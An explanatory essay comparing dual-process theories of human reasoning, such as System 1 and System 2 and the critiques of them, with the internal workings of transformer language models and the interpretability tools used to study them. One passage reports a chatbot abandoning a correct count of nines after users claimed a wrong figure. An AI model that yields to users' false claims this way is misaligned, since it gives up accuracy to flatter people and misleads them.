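# Dual-process and rival cognitive models as accounts of what happens inside large language models

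## What do dual-process theories claim, and what in a language model could they describe?

Dual-process theories in psychology claim that human thinking comes in two kinds, one quick and intuitive, the other slow and deliberate. The distinction is ancient, and psychologists studying reasoning developed it into a research programme in the 1970s and 1980s. Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made it famous as System 1 and System 2. AI researchers have borrowed the vocabulary for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Whether the distinction fits depends on what the psychological theories claim and what inside a model those claims could describe.

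### Two kinds of thinking

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The first answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, because the bat then costs $1.05 and the pair $1.10. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, used this as the first question in a three-question test given to 3,428 people, most of them American undergraduates. Only 17 percent got all three questions right, and 33 percent got none.

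Frederick had several reasons to think that the wrong answer comes first even to people who end up with the right one. Respondents often crossed out 10 cents and wrote 5 cents next to it, but never the reverse. Those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92 percent of people would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62 percent, presumably because they had noticed the trap. Respondents also made far fewer mistakes when the problem didn't invite an easy answer, such as when a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel.

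Logic puzzles show a similar conflict. Suppose someone argues that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. In 1983 experiments described in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013), participants accepted this argument as valid 71 percent of the time. It is invalid, because the premises allow every addictive thing to be an expensive cigarette. Participants accepted another argument of the same form only 10 percent of the time. It said that no millionaires are hard workers and some rich people are hard workers, so some millionaires are not rich. Psychologists call this influence of a conclusion's plausibility on judgments of validity the content effect, or belief bias. Validity also affected the participants' answers. They accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones, 89 percent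 of the time when the conclusion was believable and 56 percent when it was unbelievable. Language models also show the content effect, though perhaps for different reasons.

In both puzzles an effortless response competes with one that takes work. Kahneman attributes the effortless kind to System 1 and the laborious kind to System 2, labels the psychologist Keith Stanovich introduced in 1999. Frederick illustrates the difference with two tasks. People recognise their maths teacher at the classroom door instantly, whatever their intelligence, but no number comes to mind when they try to find the square root of 19,163 to two decimal places. Over the years theorists attached many paired properties to this contrast. The table lists the main ones, with the standing Evans and Stanovich assign to each.

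| Type 1 (intuitive) | Type 2 (reflective) | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Needs no working memory | Needs working memory | Defining |
| Autonomous | Supports hypothetical thinking | Defining |
| Fast | Slow | Frequent correlate |
| Parallel | Serial | Frequent correlate |
| Associative | Rule-based | Frequent correlate |
| Automatic | Controlled | Frequent correlate |
| Nonconscious | Conscious | Frequent correlate |
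| Evolved early | Evolved late | Only in theories of two systems |

The dual-process distinction most relevant to neural networks is between associative and rule-based systems, and its best-known defence is Sloman's *The Empirical Case for Two Systems of Reasoning* (1996). Some cognitive scientists at the time modelled the mind as a network that passes activation along many learned links at once. Others modelled it as a device that manipulates symbols one step after another, as a conventional computer does. Sloman proposed that it is both. For example, a shopper sometimes just knows the change due and sometimes has to calculate it. Sloman called one system associative because its computations reflect similarity and closeness in time, and the other rule-based because it operates on symbolic structures with logical content and variables. A variable is a slot that anything can fill, so "if every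 A is a B, then this A is a B" holds for both robins and invented creatures. In Sloman's account, the two systems run side by side, and the rule-based one can suppress the associative one, but not completely.

Sloman's main evidence was that a person can be drawn to two contradictory answers at once. In a problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about social justice. People are asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. In some trials more than 80 percent chose the feminist bank teller, although a conjunction can never be more probable than one of its parts. Sloman reported that he understood and accepted the proof but still felt that the feminist bank teller was more likely. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould wrote of a little homunculus in his head that kept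 shouting at him to read the description. Sloman compared the experience to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them.

Mugg (2013), in *Simultaneous Contradictory Belief and the Two-Systems Hypothesis*, sets out the argument that people must have more than one reasoning system because they hold contradictory answers to one problem at the same time, and a single system cannot give contradictory outputs for one input at one time. Mugg accepts the logic but doubts that people hold both answers simultaneously. In one of Sloman's experiments, participants learned that all electronic equipment has some invented property and judged how probable it was that all kitchen appliances have it. Those who believed that every kitchen appliance is electronic gave an average probability of 0.76, although logic requires 1. In interviews afterwards,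 they agreed that there was good reason to answer 1 but also found their lower figure sensible. They may, however, have held first one view and then the other. For the claim that both answers are present together in the Linda problem, Sloman relied on his own introspection and that of five colleagues in his department. The familiar experience of being drawn to two answers is therefore weak evidence about how many mechanisms produce it.

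### Two types or two systems

Evans and Stanovich, two leading defenders of the dual-process view, rely much less on the list of paired properties and keep only two defining features. Type 1 processing is autonomous, meaning that it runs whenever its trigger appears and makes minimal demands on working memory, the small mental workspace that holds what a person is currently thinking about. Type 2 processing requires working memory and involves cognitive decoupling, the ability to keep a supposition apart from what one believes, as one must when asking what would follow if the ball cost 5 cents. The other properties in the table are correlates that may be absent. A fast response need not come from Type 1 processing, and either type can produce right or wrong answers. Even an abstract rule is Type 1 if someone has practised it until it runs automatically.

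The narrower definition suits experiments because researchers can burden working memory. In *Dual Processing in Reasoning*, De Neys had people solve reasoning problems while doing a second task. The extra load harmed correct reasoning when a conclusion's believability conflicted with its logic, but not when belief pointed to the right answer. Time pressure has a similar effect. Both make people choose the believable answer over the logical one more often. Evans and Stanovich point out that a task that had merely become harder should produce more random errors instead.

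Evans, Stanovich and Kahneman also disagree with Sloman about timing. In Sloman's *parallel-competitive* arrangement, both kinds of processing start together and any conflict between them is resolved afterwards. The other three favour a *default-interventionist* arrangement, in which Type 1 processing first supplies an answer and Type 2 processing then may or may not replace it.

The claim that the mind contains two systems goes further than the claims above. Sorensen (2016), in *The Unity of Higher Cognition*, separates them using a distinction by the philosopher Richard Samuels. The dual-cluster thesis holds that the properties of thinking come in two bundles. The dual-systems thesis adds that two separate mechanisms produce the bundles. In 2003 Evans described the stronger view as positing "two minds in one brain", an old one that humans share with other animals and a recent, distinctively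 human one. A decade later he and Stanovich had given up the labels System 1 and System 2 because they suggest exactly two mechanisms, whereas there are many autonomous processes, with little in common besides autonomy. They add that Kahneman and Sloman often mean little more by "system" than a type of processing. Psychologists still dispute even the dual-cluster thesis. In a language model, hasty and careful styles of answer are easy to observe from outside, but only an examination of the computation can show whether two mechanisms produce them.

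### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a neural-network design from 2017. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers, typically thousands long. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, from about a dozen in small models to a hundred or more in large ones. Each layer usually contains an attention block and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP.

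Attention moves information between positions in the text. Each attention block contains many heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head compares a vector computed at that position (the query) with vectors computed at that position and all earlier ones (the keys). It turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, then combines information from those positions in proportion to the weights. In the bat-and-ball problem, a head at the final word "ball" might bring in information from the phrase about the price difference. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

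Each block adds its output to its input. If x is the vector at some position, the attention block turns it into x + attention(x), and the MLP turns that sum, y, into y + MLP(y). Engineers call this running total the residual stream. Every component takes its input from it and adds its output to it, so an early layer's contribution stays available to all later layers unless one of them subtracts it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

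One run through all the layers is a forward pass, and it yields a probability for each possible next token. To write a sentence, the program picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again. The weights, the numbers in those matrices, are set in training and stay fixed throughout. A model can answer the bat-and-ball problem immediately, with "5" or "10" as its first token, or it can first write out the equation and solve it line by line. Such intermediate text is called a chain of thought. Within one pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so the number of layers limits how many steps the model can carry out in sequence. A chain of thought allows more steps because each written token enters the next pass at the bottom, making any result it carries available to every layer. Later passes can also attend to vectors computed at earlier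 positions, so the visible words need not contain all the information the model carries forward.

### Where a duality could lie

A transformer offers at least four places to look for two kinds of processing, and they correspond to different versions of the psychological theory.

One contrast that dual-process theories could describe is between components within a single pass. Heads and MLPs in the same network can form several circuits, sets of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. If two circuits promote different next tokens, the residual stream sums their contributions, which would resemble Sloman's parallel competition. But parallel paths alone are weak evidence for a dual-process account, because transformers normally have them. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) followed the computation in an 18-layer model at Anthropic as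 it completed the acronym of a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group". The prompt already supplied the N, and three main paths ran from the remaining words, each promoting one initial in its proper position, to produce "DAG". These paths work in much the same way and contribute to a single answer, whereas a dual-process reading needs paths that work on different principles and can promote different answers.

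Early and late layers are another candidate. If the middle layers favoured "10 cents" and the last layers replaced it with "5 cents", that would look like a default answer followed by an intervention. But in a standard transformer every token passes through the same layers however hard the question is, so the late correction would not be an optional extra effort.

The most popular candidate is the difference between one pass and many. Geoffrey Hinton made a similar distinction in 1990 for an older kind of network. *How Do We Tell an Association From a Rule?* (Gigerenzer and Regier, 1996) describes how he separated inferences that a network completes by settling once into a stable state from inferences that require a series of settlings, with different contents in the variables each time. Sloman classed a single settling as associative and a series as rule-based. Gigerenzer and Regier objected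 that the two distinctions do not coincide, because the logical answer to the Linda problem requires applying one rule once, not a series. The same doubt applies to language models, since a model might apply a rule within a single pass, and a long chain of thought might consist of associations.

AI researchers also disagree about whether a given model is System 1 or System 2. Many call an immediate answer System 1 and a chain of thought System 2. But Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a handbook for engineers, calls language models that generate text token by token "quintessential System 2 machines", and keeps System 1 for models that return a single decision, such as whether an email is spam, in one or a few passes. By that standard, even a chatbot's immediate answer of "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem comes from System 2.

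The last candidate is the distinction between in-weight and in-context learning. In-weight learning happens when training gradually adjusts the model's weights over enormous numbers of examples. In-context learning happens when a few examples in the input change the model's answers while the weights stay fixed. Neither fits the usual pairing of fast with automatic and slow with reliant on working memory. In-weight learning is slow, but the habits it produces run without further instruction, as Type 1 processes do. In-context learning takes effect within a single pass, but its dependence on material currently in the input makes it look more like working memory.

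Working memory is the hardest item to map onto a transformer. The nearest counterpart is the context, which is all the text available to the model. Attention gives every forward pass access to that text, whatever the task, so access to the context cannot separate two types of processing the way demand on working memory does in people.

### Tools for looking inside a model

Researchers can record every number in a forward pass, which is a more complete record than anyone can get from a human brain. But the numbers are hard to interpret, and researchers can answer only a limited question with each of the usual tools.

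The logit lens takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and applies the conversion to token scores that normally follows the last layer. This gives the prediction the network would make if it stopped there. The top prediction can differ between layers, for example "10" at one and "5" at another. Intermediate layers may encode information in a form that the final conversion decodes incorrectly. The method also only observes the network, so it cannot show whether a token that scores well at an intermediate layer influences the final answer.

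Activation patching directly tests whether a component influences the model's answer. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a syllogism with a believable conclusion and the same syllogism with an unbelievable one. The researcher saves one component's activations from the first run and inserts them into the second. If the second answer shifts towards the first, the component carries information that contributes to the difference between the answers. The result holds for that pair of inputs, and inputs that differ in another respect may implicate other components.

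In an ablation, the researcher disables a component by setting its output to zero or to its average value, then checks which abilities get worse. Ablation resembles the study of brain damage and shares its pitfalls. Performance can drop because later layers receive input unlike any in training, or stay high because another component compensates for the disabled one.

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. A common method is to average the activations over examples with some property, subtract the average over examples without it, and add a multiple of the difference to the residual stream while the model runs. Success shows that the direction can produce the behaviour, but not that the model ordinarily produces it this way. Large multiples also tend to damage the text in general.

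Single neurons in a model usually respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts, and one likely reason is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore train a second network to rebuild the model's activations from a much larger set of features, called sparse features because only a few may be active at once. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and too much activity among the features. Many of the features match concepts that people can name, though imperfectly, and some of the original activation always remains unexplained.

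Attribution graphs link such features into a diagram of the steps that led to one particular token. Ameisen and colleagues trained features to replace the MLPs, so they analyse a replacement model rather than the original. On its own, the largest replacement for their 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest predictions. For any single prompt, they then add correction terms that make the outputs agree exactly, and hold the attention weights at their values from the original run. Each arrow's strength is the source feature's activity times a connection weight, and the arrows that reach a feature sum to its input. Pruning removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20 percent, but it can still leave tens of thousands of arrows.

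Identical outputs can come from different mechanisms, so the team also altered features inside the original model and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. The effects were mostly of the kind predicted, with some deviations. A larger gap is that the graphs treat attention weights as fixed, so they show what information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it. In the companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the Anthropic researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

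## Do psychologists agree that people have two systems?

Psychologists do not agree that people have two systems, and some doubt that there are even two types of processing. Those who accept two types disagree about the order in which they operate. Psychologists have to infer how people reason from answers, response times, confidence ratings and brain scans, and several mechanisms can fit the same evidence.

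### Four accounts of the bat and the ball

The competing accounts differ over what happens between reading the bat-and-ball problem and answering "5 cents".

In the default-interventionist account of Evans, Stanovich and Kahneman, people given the bat-and-ball problem first think of 10 cents, with no competing answer in mind, and only then start to deliberate. Correct answers should therefore come late, and time pressure should prevent most of them. In Sloman's parallel-competitive account, someone who blurts out 10 cents has already started calculating but answers before finishing.

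In hybrid accounts, intuition has a larger role. Both 10 cents and the correct answer to the bat-and-ball problem, 5 cents, can come to mind without deliberation, at least in people with enough practice at arithmetic. Deliberation starts only if neither answer is clearly stronger. The psychologist Wim De Neys calls the quick correct answers logical intuitions.

Single-process accounts hold that one kind of process produces both answers. The process may run for more or less time, or apply an easier or harder rule, but these are differences of degree. Because harder rules take more processing, these accounts, like dual-process accounts, predict that correct answers take longer on average. Slower correct answers therefore cannot show whether people have one kind of process or two.

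### Do the paired properties belong together?

In 2009 the psychologists Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued that two-system theories rest on three false premises. The first is that each property has two distinct values, so that a process is either fast or slow, not just faster or slower than another. The second is that these values line up, so that fast processes are also effortless and unconscious. The third, known as isolability, is that each system can operate independently of the other. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer (2011), in *Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Are Based on Common Principles*, summarise this critique and add that six two-valued properties allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, 62 of which would be empty if the properties aligned perfectly.

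In "The Mythical Number Two" (2018), David Melnikoff and John Bargh focused on whether being conscious, efficient, intentional and controllable go together in mental processes. Their reply to critics, "The Insidious Number Two" (2018), restates the argument that nobody has shown that these properties correlate, and that there are good reasons to think they don't. Melnikoff and Bargh also argue that the properties are incoherent, because each lumps together several different things. They conclude that psychologists should stop dividing mental processes into two types.

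The online essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* relays several of the critics' examples. Skilled typists don't monitor each keystroke, but they never start typing without intending to. In the bat-and-ball problem, people can't control the thought of 10 cents, but it occurs only to someone who intends to solve the problem. People can also be conscious of one part of a process and not another, as when they know what they decided but not that an earlier word or image influenced them.

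Mixed cases matter because the list of properties is useful only if it supports inferences. If unconscious processes are usually associative, we can infer that a process is probably associative from the fact that it is unconscious. Sorensen, following Samuels, calls the mixing of properties the crossover problem. Occasional exceptions would only shorten the list, but crossover among most of the properties would make the inferences worthless. For example, people judge how large a number an Arabic numeral represents automatically, in about 200 milliseconds, although such numerals are far too recent for this ability to belong to an evolutionarily old system.

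Evans and Stanovich can accept mixed cases because they treat most of the properties as correlates, not defining features. They know of no theorist who required perfect alignment, and they doubt that any psychological theory could pass the 64-cell test. They accept that thinking varies continuously in effort but place that variation within Type 2. For example, someone working through the bat-and-ball equation uses working memory whether they do it carefully or casually.

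The psychologist Gordon Pennycook and four co-authors, including De Neys, Evans and Stanovich, replied similarly to Melnikoff and Bargh, arguing that a dual-process theory could rest on a single dichotomy. Melnikoff and Bargh responded that a defining feature that correlates with no others yields no predictions. They also quoted recent passages in which their critics still described Type 1 processing as fast and Type 2 as slow.

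This response works only against a theory with no correlates, and Evans and Stanovich's theory has some. They predict, for example, that people with higher cognitive ability will do better only when a problem requires difficult abstract reasoning. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards marked A, D, 3 and 7 and must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. Only about 10 percent choose the correct cards, the A and the 7. In some realistic versions, the answer is easy to see, and the link between ability and success largely disappears. But a single-process theorist would also expect ability to matter less when a task gets easier.

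### Can intuition follow rules?

Kruglanski and Gigerenzer also challenge the idea that intuition is associative while deliberation follows rules. They define a rule as a mentally represented link of the form "if these cues, then this judgment". Someone who gets up because the alarm has sounded follows a rule in this sense, but a falling apple only behaves as Newton's laws describe.

They argue that even the quickest judgments follow such rules. For example, dots shaded at the top look like hollows and dots shaded at the bottom look like bumps, because the visual system interprets shading as if light came from a single source above. Deliberate judgments also follow rules, such as those of logic or statistics. The same rule can even produce both kinds of judgment. People often use the recognition heuristic, which favours whichever option they have heard of, without deciding to, but the stock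 analyst Peter Lynch suggested it as a deliberate investment strategy. Following rules therefore can't distinguish deliberation from intuition.

Evans and Stanovich accept that both types of processing follow rules but consider this beside the point, because two separate mechanisms could both do so. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer also define rules broadly enough to make their conclusion easy to reach. They count unconsciously applied associations as rules, whereas Sloman reserved the word for operations on variables. Their argument undermines "rule-based" as a label for Type 2 processing but doesn't settle how many mechanisms there are.

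Their own theory is a stronger challenge to the dual-process view. The task and a person's memory determine which rules are available, and the person selects among them according to how much mental capacity is free and how well each rule seems to suit the situation. Someone who is rushed or distracted can apply only easy rules, such as accepting a believable conclusion. The main experimental evidence for two types of thinking is that belief bias increases under time pressure or when people have to do a second task, and this theory explains that increase without assuming two types.

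Evans and Stanovich find it implausible that a single process produces both intuitive and reasoned answers, because the two seem to differ in kind. People can usually explain the reasoning behind a correct answer, but Evans and Stanovich know of nobody who gave belief bias as the reason for a wrong one. When people give logical answers that go against their beliefs, brain-imaging studies show activity in parts of the right prefrontal cortex associated with executive control. These differences fit two types of processing, but they could also come from a single process that uses more of the brain and becomes easier to report as it applies harder rules.

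### First answers and second thoughts

Many dual-process theories assume that on problems with a tempting wrong answer, only deliberation can produce the right one. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, calls this assumption exclusivity and argues that the evidence for it is weak. If it were true, preventing deliberation would eliminate most correct answers. In one of the largest studies of reasoning biases, by Lawson, Larrick and Soll, constraints on deliberation lowered average accuracy on a wide range of classic problems only from 62 to 52 percent. The effect on choices between keeping and sharing money is also small. A 2019 meta-analysis by David Rand found that limiting deliberation or encouraging intuition increased cooperative choices by an average of 3.1 percent.

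Two-response experiments test exclusivity more directly. Participants first give the answer that comes to mind, usually against a deadline, while remembering something else, or both. They then see the problem again and give a final answer with no time limit. If people reach the correct final answer by correcting an intuition, most of their first answers should be wrong. In the studies De Neys reviews, their first answers are typically already correct, and changing from wrong to right is the exception. Similarly, in studies of moral dilemmas and of sharing, people who end with the supposedly deliberate choice have usually made it from the start.

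These results undermine the corrective account where it seemed strongest. In Frederick's study, respondents who crossed out 10 cents and wrote 5 cents had clearly corrected themselves, but that didn't show how many others thought of 5 cents straight away. The results also count against Melnikoff and Bargh's claim that nearly everyone new to the problem thinks of 10 cents first.

Even people who answer wrongly often show signs of having registered the right answer. In one problem, people can win a prize by drawing a red marble from either a small tray, where 1 marble in 10 is red, or a large tray, where 9 in 100 are. The small tray gives better odds, but many people choose the large one because it holds more red marbles. Researchers compare such problems with versions in which the same choice has both more red marbles and better odds, for instance because the large tray holds 11 red marbles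 instead of 9. People who answer the first version wrongly tend to take longer and feel less confident than they do on the second, even when time pressure or another task limits deliberation. A few studies have not found this effect.

De Neys concedes that no experiment can rule out a brief moment of deliberation before the first answer. Dual-process theories don't specify how many seconds of thinking count as deliberation, so a defender of exclusivity can always say that the deadline was too long. But shortening the deadline or making the memory task harder usually doesn't change the results.

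People may also reach a correct first answer without logical reasoning. In one experiment by Bence Bago and De Neys, participants who got the right answer immediately often struggled to justify it, but could usually do so after deliberating. Other researchers have suggested that people make quick judgments of validity using surface features that happen to accompany valid arguments. The two-response results therefore show that people can reach the right answer by intuition, but not that intuition works the same way as deliberation.

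### What starts deliberation?

De Neys also has a conceptual objection to exclusivity. In the default-interventionist account, people deliberate when their intuition conflicts with the answer they would reach by deliberating. But if only deliberation can produce that answer, they would have to deliberate before they could detect the conflict. A less demanding form of deliberation can't solve this, because if it could produce the answer, the demanding form would be unnecessary. A third system that compares the two answers can't solve it either, because it would still need both answers.

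The parallel-competitive account avoids the problem by assuming that deliberation always runs, but De Neys considers this wasteful when both processes would agree. Intuition would also lose its speed if people had to wait for deliberation to finish before knowing whether the answers conflicted. The remaining option is that people never start deliberating on their own once an intuition has supplied an answer. This is consistent, but it can't explain how some people overcome a wrong intuition unprompted.

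De Neys concludes that the conflict must arise between intuitions. In his working model, each has a strength between 0 and 1, and uncertainty is

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

where I₁ and I₂ are the strengths of the two intuitions. Deliberation starts when U rises above a threshold and stops when it falls below it.

Suppose the threshold is 0.7. If someone's intuition for 10 cents has a strength of 0.8 and their intuition for 5 cents has a strength of 0.3, their uncertainty is 0.5, so they say 10 cents with some doubt but without deliberating. Strengths of 0.7 and 0.6 give an uncertainty of 0.9, so deliberation begins. It may weaken one answer or find an argument for the other, and it ends once the gap between the two strengths is wide enough. Someone with a strength of 0.2 for 10 cents and 0.8 for 5 cents says 5 cents at once. If nothing comes to mind, both strengths are zero, uncertainty is 1 and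 the person has to think.

The formula assigns the same uncertainty, U, to two very weak intuitions as to two very strong ones, which De Neys admits is probably too simple. He suggests multiplying U by the strengths of both intuitions so that conflicts between strong ones count for more. But that would make uncertainty zero when nothing comes to mind, which is when the original model predicts the most deliberation. The model also assumes that practice turns deliberate answers into intuitions. De Neys acknowledges that there is little direct evidence for this, although some early training studies are promising.

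*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published De Neys's article with 34 commentaries, some of which disputed its main claim. In *A view from mindreading on fast-and-slow thinking*, Low, Butterfill and Michael (2023) see abundant evidence for exclusivity in research on how people work out what others believe or intend. That research usually records indirect behaviour as well as explicit answers, whereas De Neys relies mostly on explicit choices. The philosopher Aliya Dewey argues that exclusivity is still coherent if it concerns how people select a response.

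Other commentators think De Neys concedes too much to the dual-process view. Feiman (2023), in *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence*, objects that researchers can learn little about how a process works on its own from tasks in which another process interferes with it. That limits what anyone, including De Neys, can infer from the bat-and-ball problem. Dunn and co-authors (2023) see little reason to keep the distinction between intuition and deliberation. They would treat reasoning as a decision based on several cues and explain it with existing models of decision-making that specify the details De Neys leaves out.

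### Can data settle the dispute?

The working model does not depend on whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind or only in degree. De Neys had already argued in *On Dual- and Single-Process Models of Thinking* (2021) that no good evidence settles that question and that psychologists should drop it. He argued that even an answer would be irrelevant to their work. If the mind has a single process that runs at different intensities, psychologists still have to explain what changes the intensity, just as they would have to explain what starts a second process.

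In *Reframing Single- and Dual-Process Theories as Cognitive Models*, Dewey replied that the dispute matters if psychologists ask whether thinking implements one type of algorithm or two. Dewey argued that the answer would be as relevant as knowing whether the brain's two main visual pathways process information in the same way. De Neys (2021) remained unconvinced in *Analytic Engagement and the Perils of Reframing the Dual- and Single-Process Models Debate*.

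Forst and Glöckner (2026) ran an experiment close to the test Dewey wanted, reported in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*. In each of 60 trials, participants chose between two stocks using predictions from four experts with known track records. The researchers asked 67 people to decide quickly and intuitively and 61 to take their time and reflect. They compared several models with each person's choices, decision times and confidence. Some models worked step by step, for example by following the most reliable expert who favoured one stock over the other. Another was a network in which activation flows back and forth between the predictions and the options until it settles.

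The instructions to reflect slowed people down, made their decisions feel more conscious, and brought their choices closer to the rational standard. But the instructions did not shift people towards step-by-step strategies, and the network model fitted most participants best in both groups. This is good evidence that deliberation can use the same process as intuition. It is weaker evidence against Evans and Stanovich, because the task kept all the information on the screen and did not require participants to reason from suppositions they didn't believe.

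Observing the mechanism itself could distinguish the four accounts more directly than answers and response times can. For each account, the table gives an observation that would favour it in either a brain or an artificial network.

| Account | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Default-interventionist | Only the intuitive answer is present at first. An additional process, which runs on some problems and not others, then produces the alternative. |
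| Parallel-competitive | Two computations that work on different principles start together on every problem, and disabling one leaves the other's answer intact. |
| Hybrid | Both answers are present before any additional processing. Such processing starts when they are close in strength and stops when one clearly dominates. |
| Single-process | The same components perform the same kind of operation for quick and considered answers, and only the amount of processing or the difficulty of the rule varies. |

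## Are neural networks associative machines, or can they follow rules?

Neural networks can learn to follow rules, at least in the sense of applying one operation to whatever content fills its variables. Researchers have found such operations inside language models, though they are less exact than those of a conventional computer program. Some networks reach the same answers by association alone. In the 1980s many cognitive scientists thought networks could only associate, and partly because of that view, people still often link neural networks with System 1.

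### The past tense and the girl John loves

Young children often say "went" correctly, then start to say "goed", and later return to "went". The usual explanation was that they had discovered the rule of adding -ed and applied it too widely. Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) offered another explanation in *On learning the past tenses of English verbs*. They built a network with one set of units for the sounds of a verb and another for the sounds of its past tense. Each unit stood for a pattern of features across three neighbouring sounds, and training adjusted the connections between the two sets. The network learned many regular and irregular forms, such as "walked" and "went", and showed some of the same stages and errors as children. Yet it contained no rule for adding -ed, so perhaps such rules only describe what speakers do.

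Steven Pinker and Alan Prince listed many of the network's failures in a 1988 reply. The network began to overuse -ed because its training moved abruptly from 10 common verbs, most of them irregular, to 420, most of them regular. It received only the sound of each verb, so it could not give "ring" and "wring" different past tenses. It also produced "membled" as the past tense of "mail". A rule that adds -ed to any stem would never make this error, because the stem is a variable that the rule leaves unchanged.

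Pinker and his colleagues later proposed that people use two mechanisms, an associative memory for irregular verbs and a rule for regular ones. According to McClelland and Patterson's *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, this predicts that children should acquire the regular ending suddenly, that it should apply to all verbs alike, and that damage should be able to disrupt the rule system separately. A single-network account predicts the opposite on each point. The way people handle invented verbs gave Pinker some support. They readily turn "spling" into "splung", which resembles "flung", but not "nist" into "nust". They accept -ed on the odd-sounding "ploamph" about as readily as on "plip", whereas the 1986 network's use of the ending depended strongly on how closely a verb resembled those it had learned. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) found it unclear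 which side had won.

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and cognitive architecture*, made a more general case against connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks. Their best-known argument has three premises:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. The best explanation is that thoughts have parts, and that mental processes operate on those parts according to how they fit together.
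3. Representations in a connectionist network have no such parts. A unit that stands for "John loves the girl" is connected to other units but contains nothing that stands for John.

Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a network can explain thought only if it implements a symbol system, in which case the symbol system provides the explanation. They could accept that training might enable a network to represent both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John", but they objected that nothing in its design ensures this. A classical symbol system does guarantee that familiar parts can appear in new combinations, as *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) explains.

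In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), Smolensky defended neural networks by distinguishing two kinds of processing. A conscious rule interpreter follows explicit instructions, as a beginner does with a textbook, while an intuitive processor handles perception, fluent speech and practised skill. The intuitive processor's variables are numerical features finer than the concepts people consciously use, so rules stated in those concepts describe it only approximately. The two processors resemble System 2 and System 1, but Smolensky did not assign them to different machinery. His earlier paper, *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation* (1987), set out to explain the rule interpreter in connectionist terms too.

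Later writers often dropped that refinement. Gronchi and Perini (2024), in *Dual-process theories of thought as potential architectures for developing neuro-symbolic AI models*, assume that System 1 corresponds to neural networks and System 2 to symbolic programs. They report that ChatGPT correctly counted 20 nines in the numbers from 1 to 100, then agreed that there were 19 when they said so. They take this to show that a statistical system has trouble with plain facts. But the chatbot may simply have tended to agree with users, in which case its change of answer tells us little about how it had counted.

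### What counts as following a rule?

The past-tense dispute was hard to settle partly because "follows a rule" can mean at least three things, and they call for different tests.

The weakest claim about rule-following is that a system's behaviour fits the rule. The philosopher Gareth Evans (a different Evans from the dual-process theorist) imagined a language with 10 names and 10 predicates, which make 100 sentences. One speaker works out each sentence from the meanings of its name and predicate, while another has memorised 100 separate meanings. Nobody could tell them apart by asking about those sentences. But if someone introduces a new name in one sentence, only the speaker who combines meanings can understand the other nine sentences that contain it. Testing whether behaviour fits a rule therefore requires cases that the learner cannot have memorised. Millière and Buckner (2024), in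 *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, recommend ruling out memorisation first, because models train on so much text that they may already have encountered a question and its answer.

Rule-based processing, in Sloman's sense, requires something inside the system to operate on variables, whatever fills them. Passing a test on new cases makes this more likely, but a system that relies on many overlapping associations might also pass. A direct test keeps an item the same and changes which variable it fills. If the system operates on variables, its answer should change as the rule predicts, even for arbitrary items.

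A system can follow a rule without representing the rule and consulting it. For example, the adding circuit in a pocket calculator works on any two numbers but does not read instructions for addition. Rumelhart and McClelland described an extreme version of the view they opposed, in which the mind stores the rules of language as propositions that the mechanisms for speaking, understanding and judging sentences all use. To test for a stored rule, researchers would have to find the state that encodes it, change that state to encode a different rule, and check that everything that depends on the rule changes accordingly.

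### Copying whatever comes next

An induction head performs one of the simplest operations on variables in a transformer. Suppose the input is "plim dorf wug zat plim" and each nonsense word is one token. The model can predict the next token, "dorf", in three steps.

1. In an early layer, an attention head at each position brings in the identity of the token before it. The position of "dorf" now also carries the information that "plim" came just before.
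2. In a later layer, the induction head at the final "plim" produces a query that matches positions preceded by "plim". The key at "dorf" fits, so most of the attention goes there.
3. The head copies the identity of the token at that position, "dorf", into the residual stream at the end of the input, which raises the score of "dorf" as the next token.

Induction heads in effect apply the rule "if A was followed by B earlier and A has just appeared again, predict B." Researchers identify these attention heads by giving the model a sequence of random tokens twice and measuring how much attention goes from each token to the one that followed its previous occurrence. Because the tokens are random, the model cannot predict the repeated sequence from associations learned in training.

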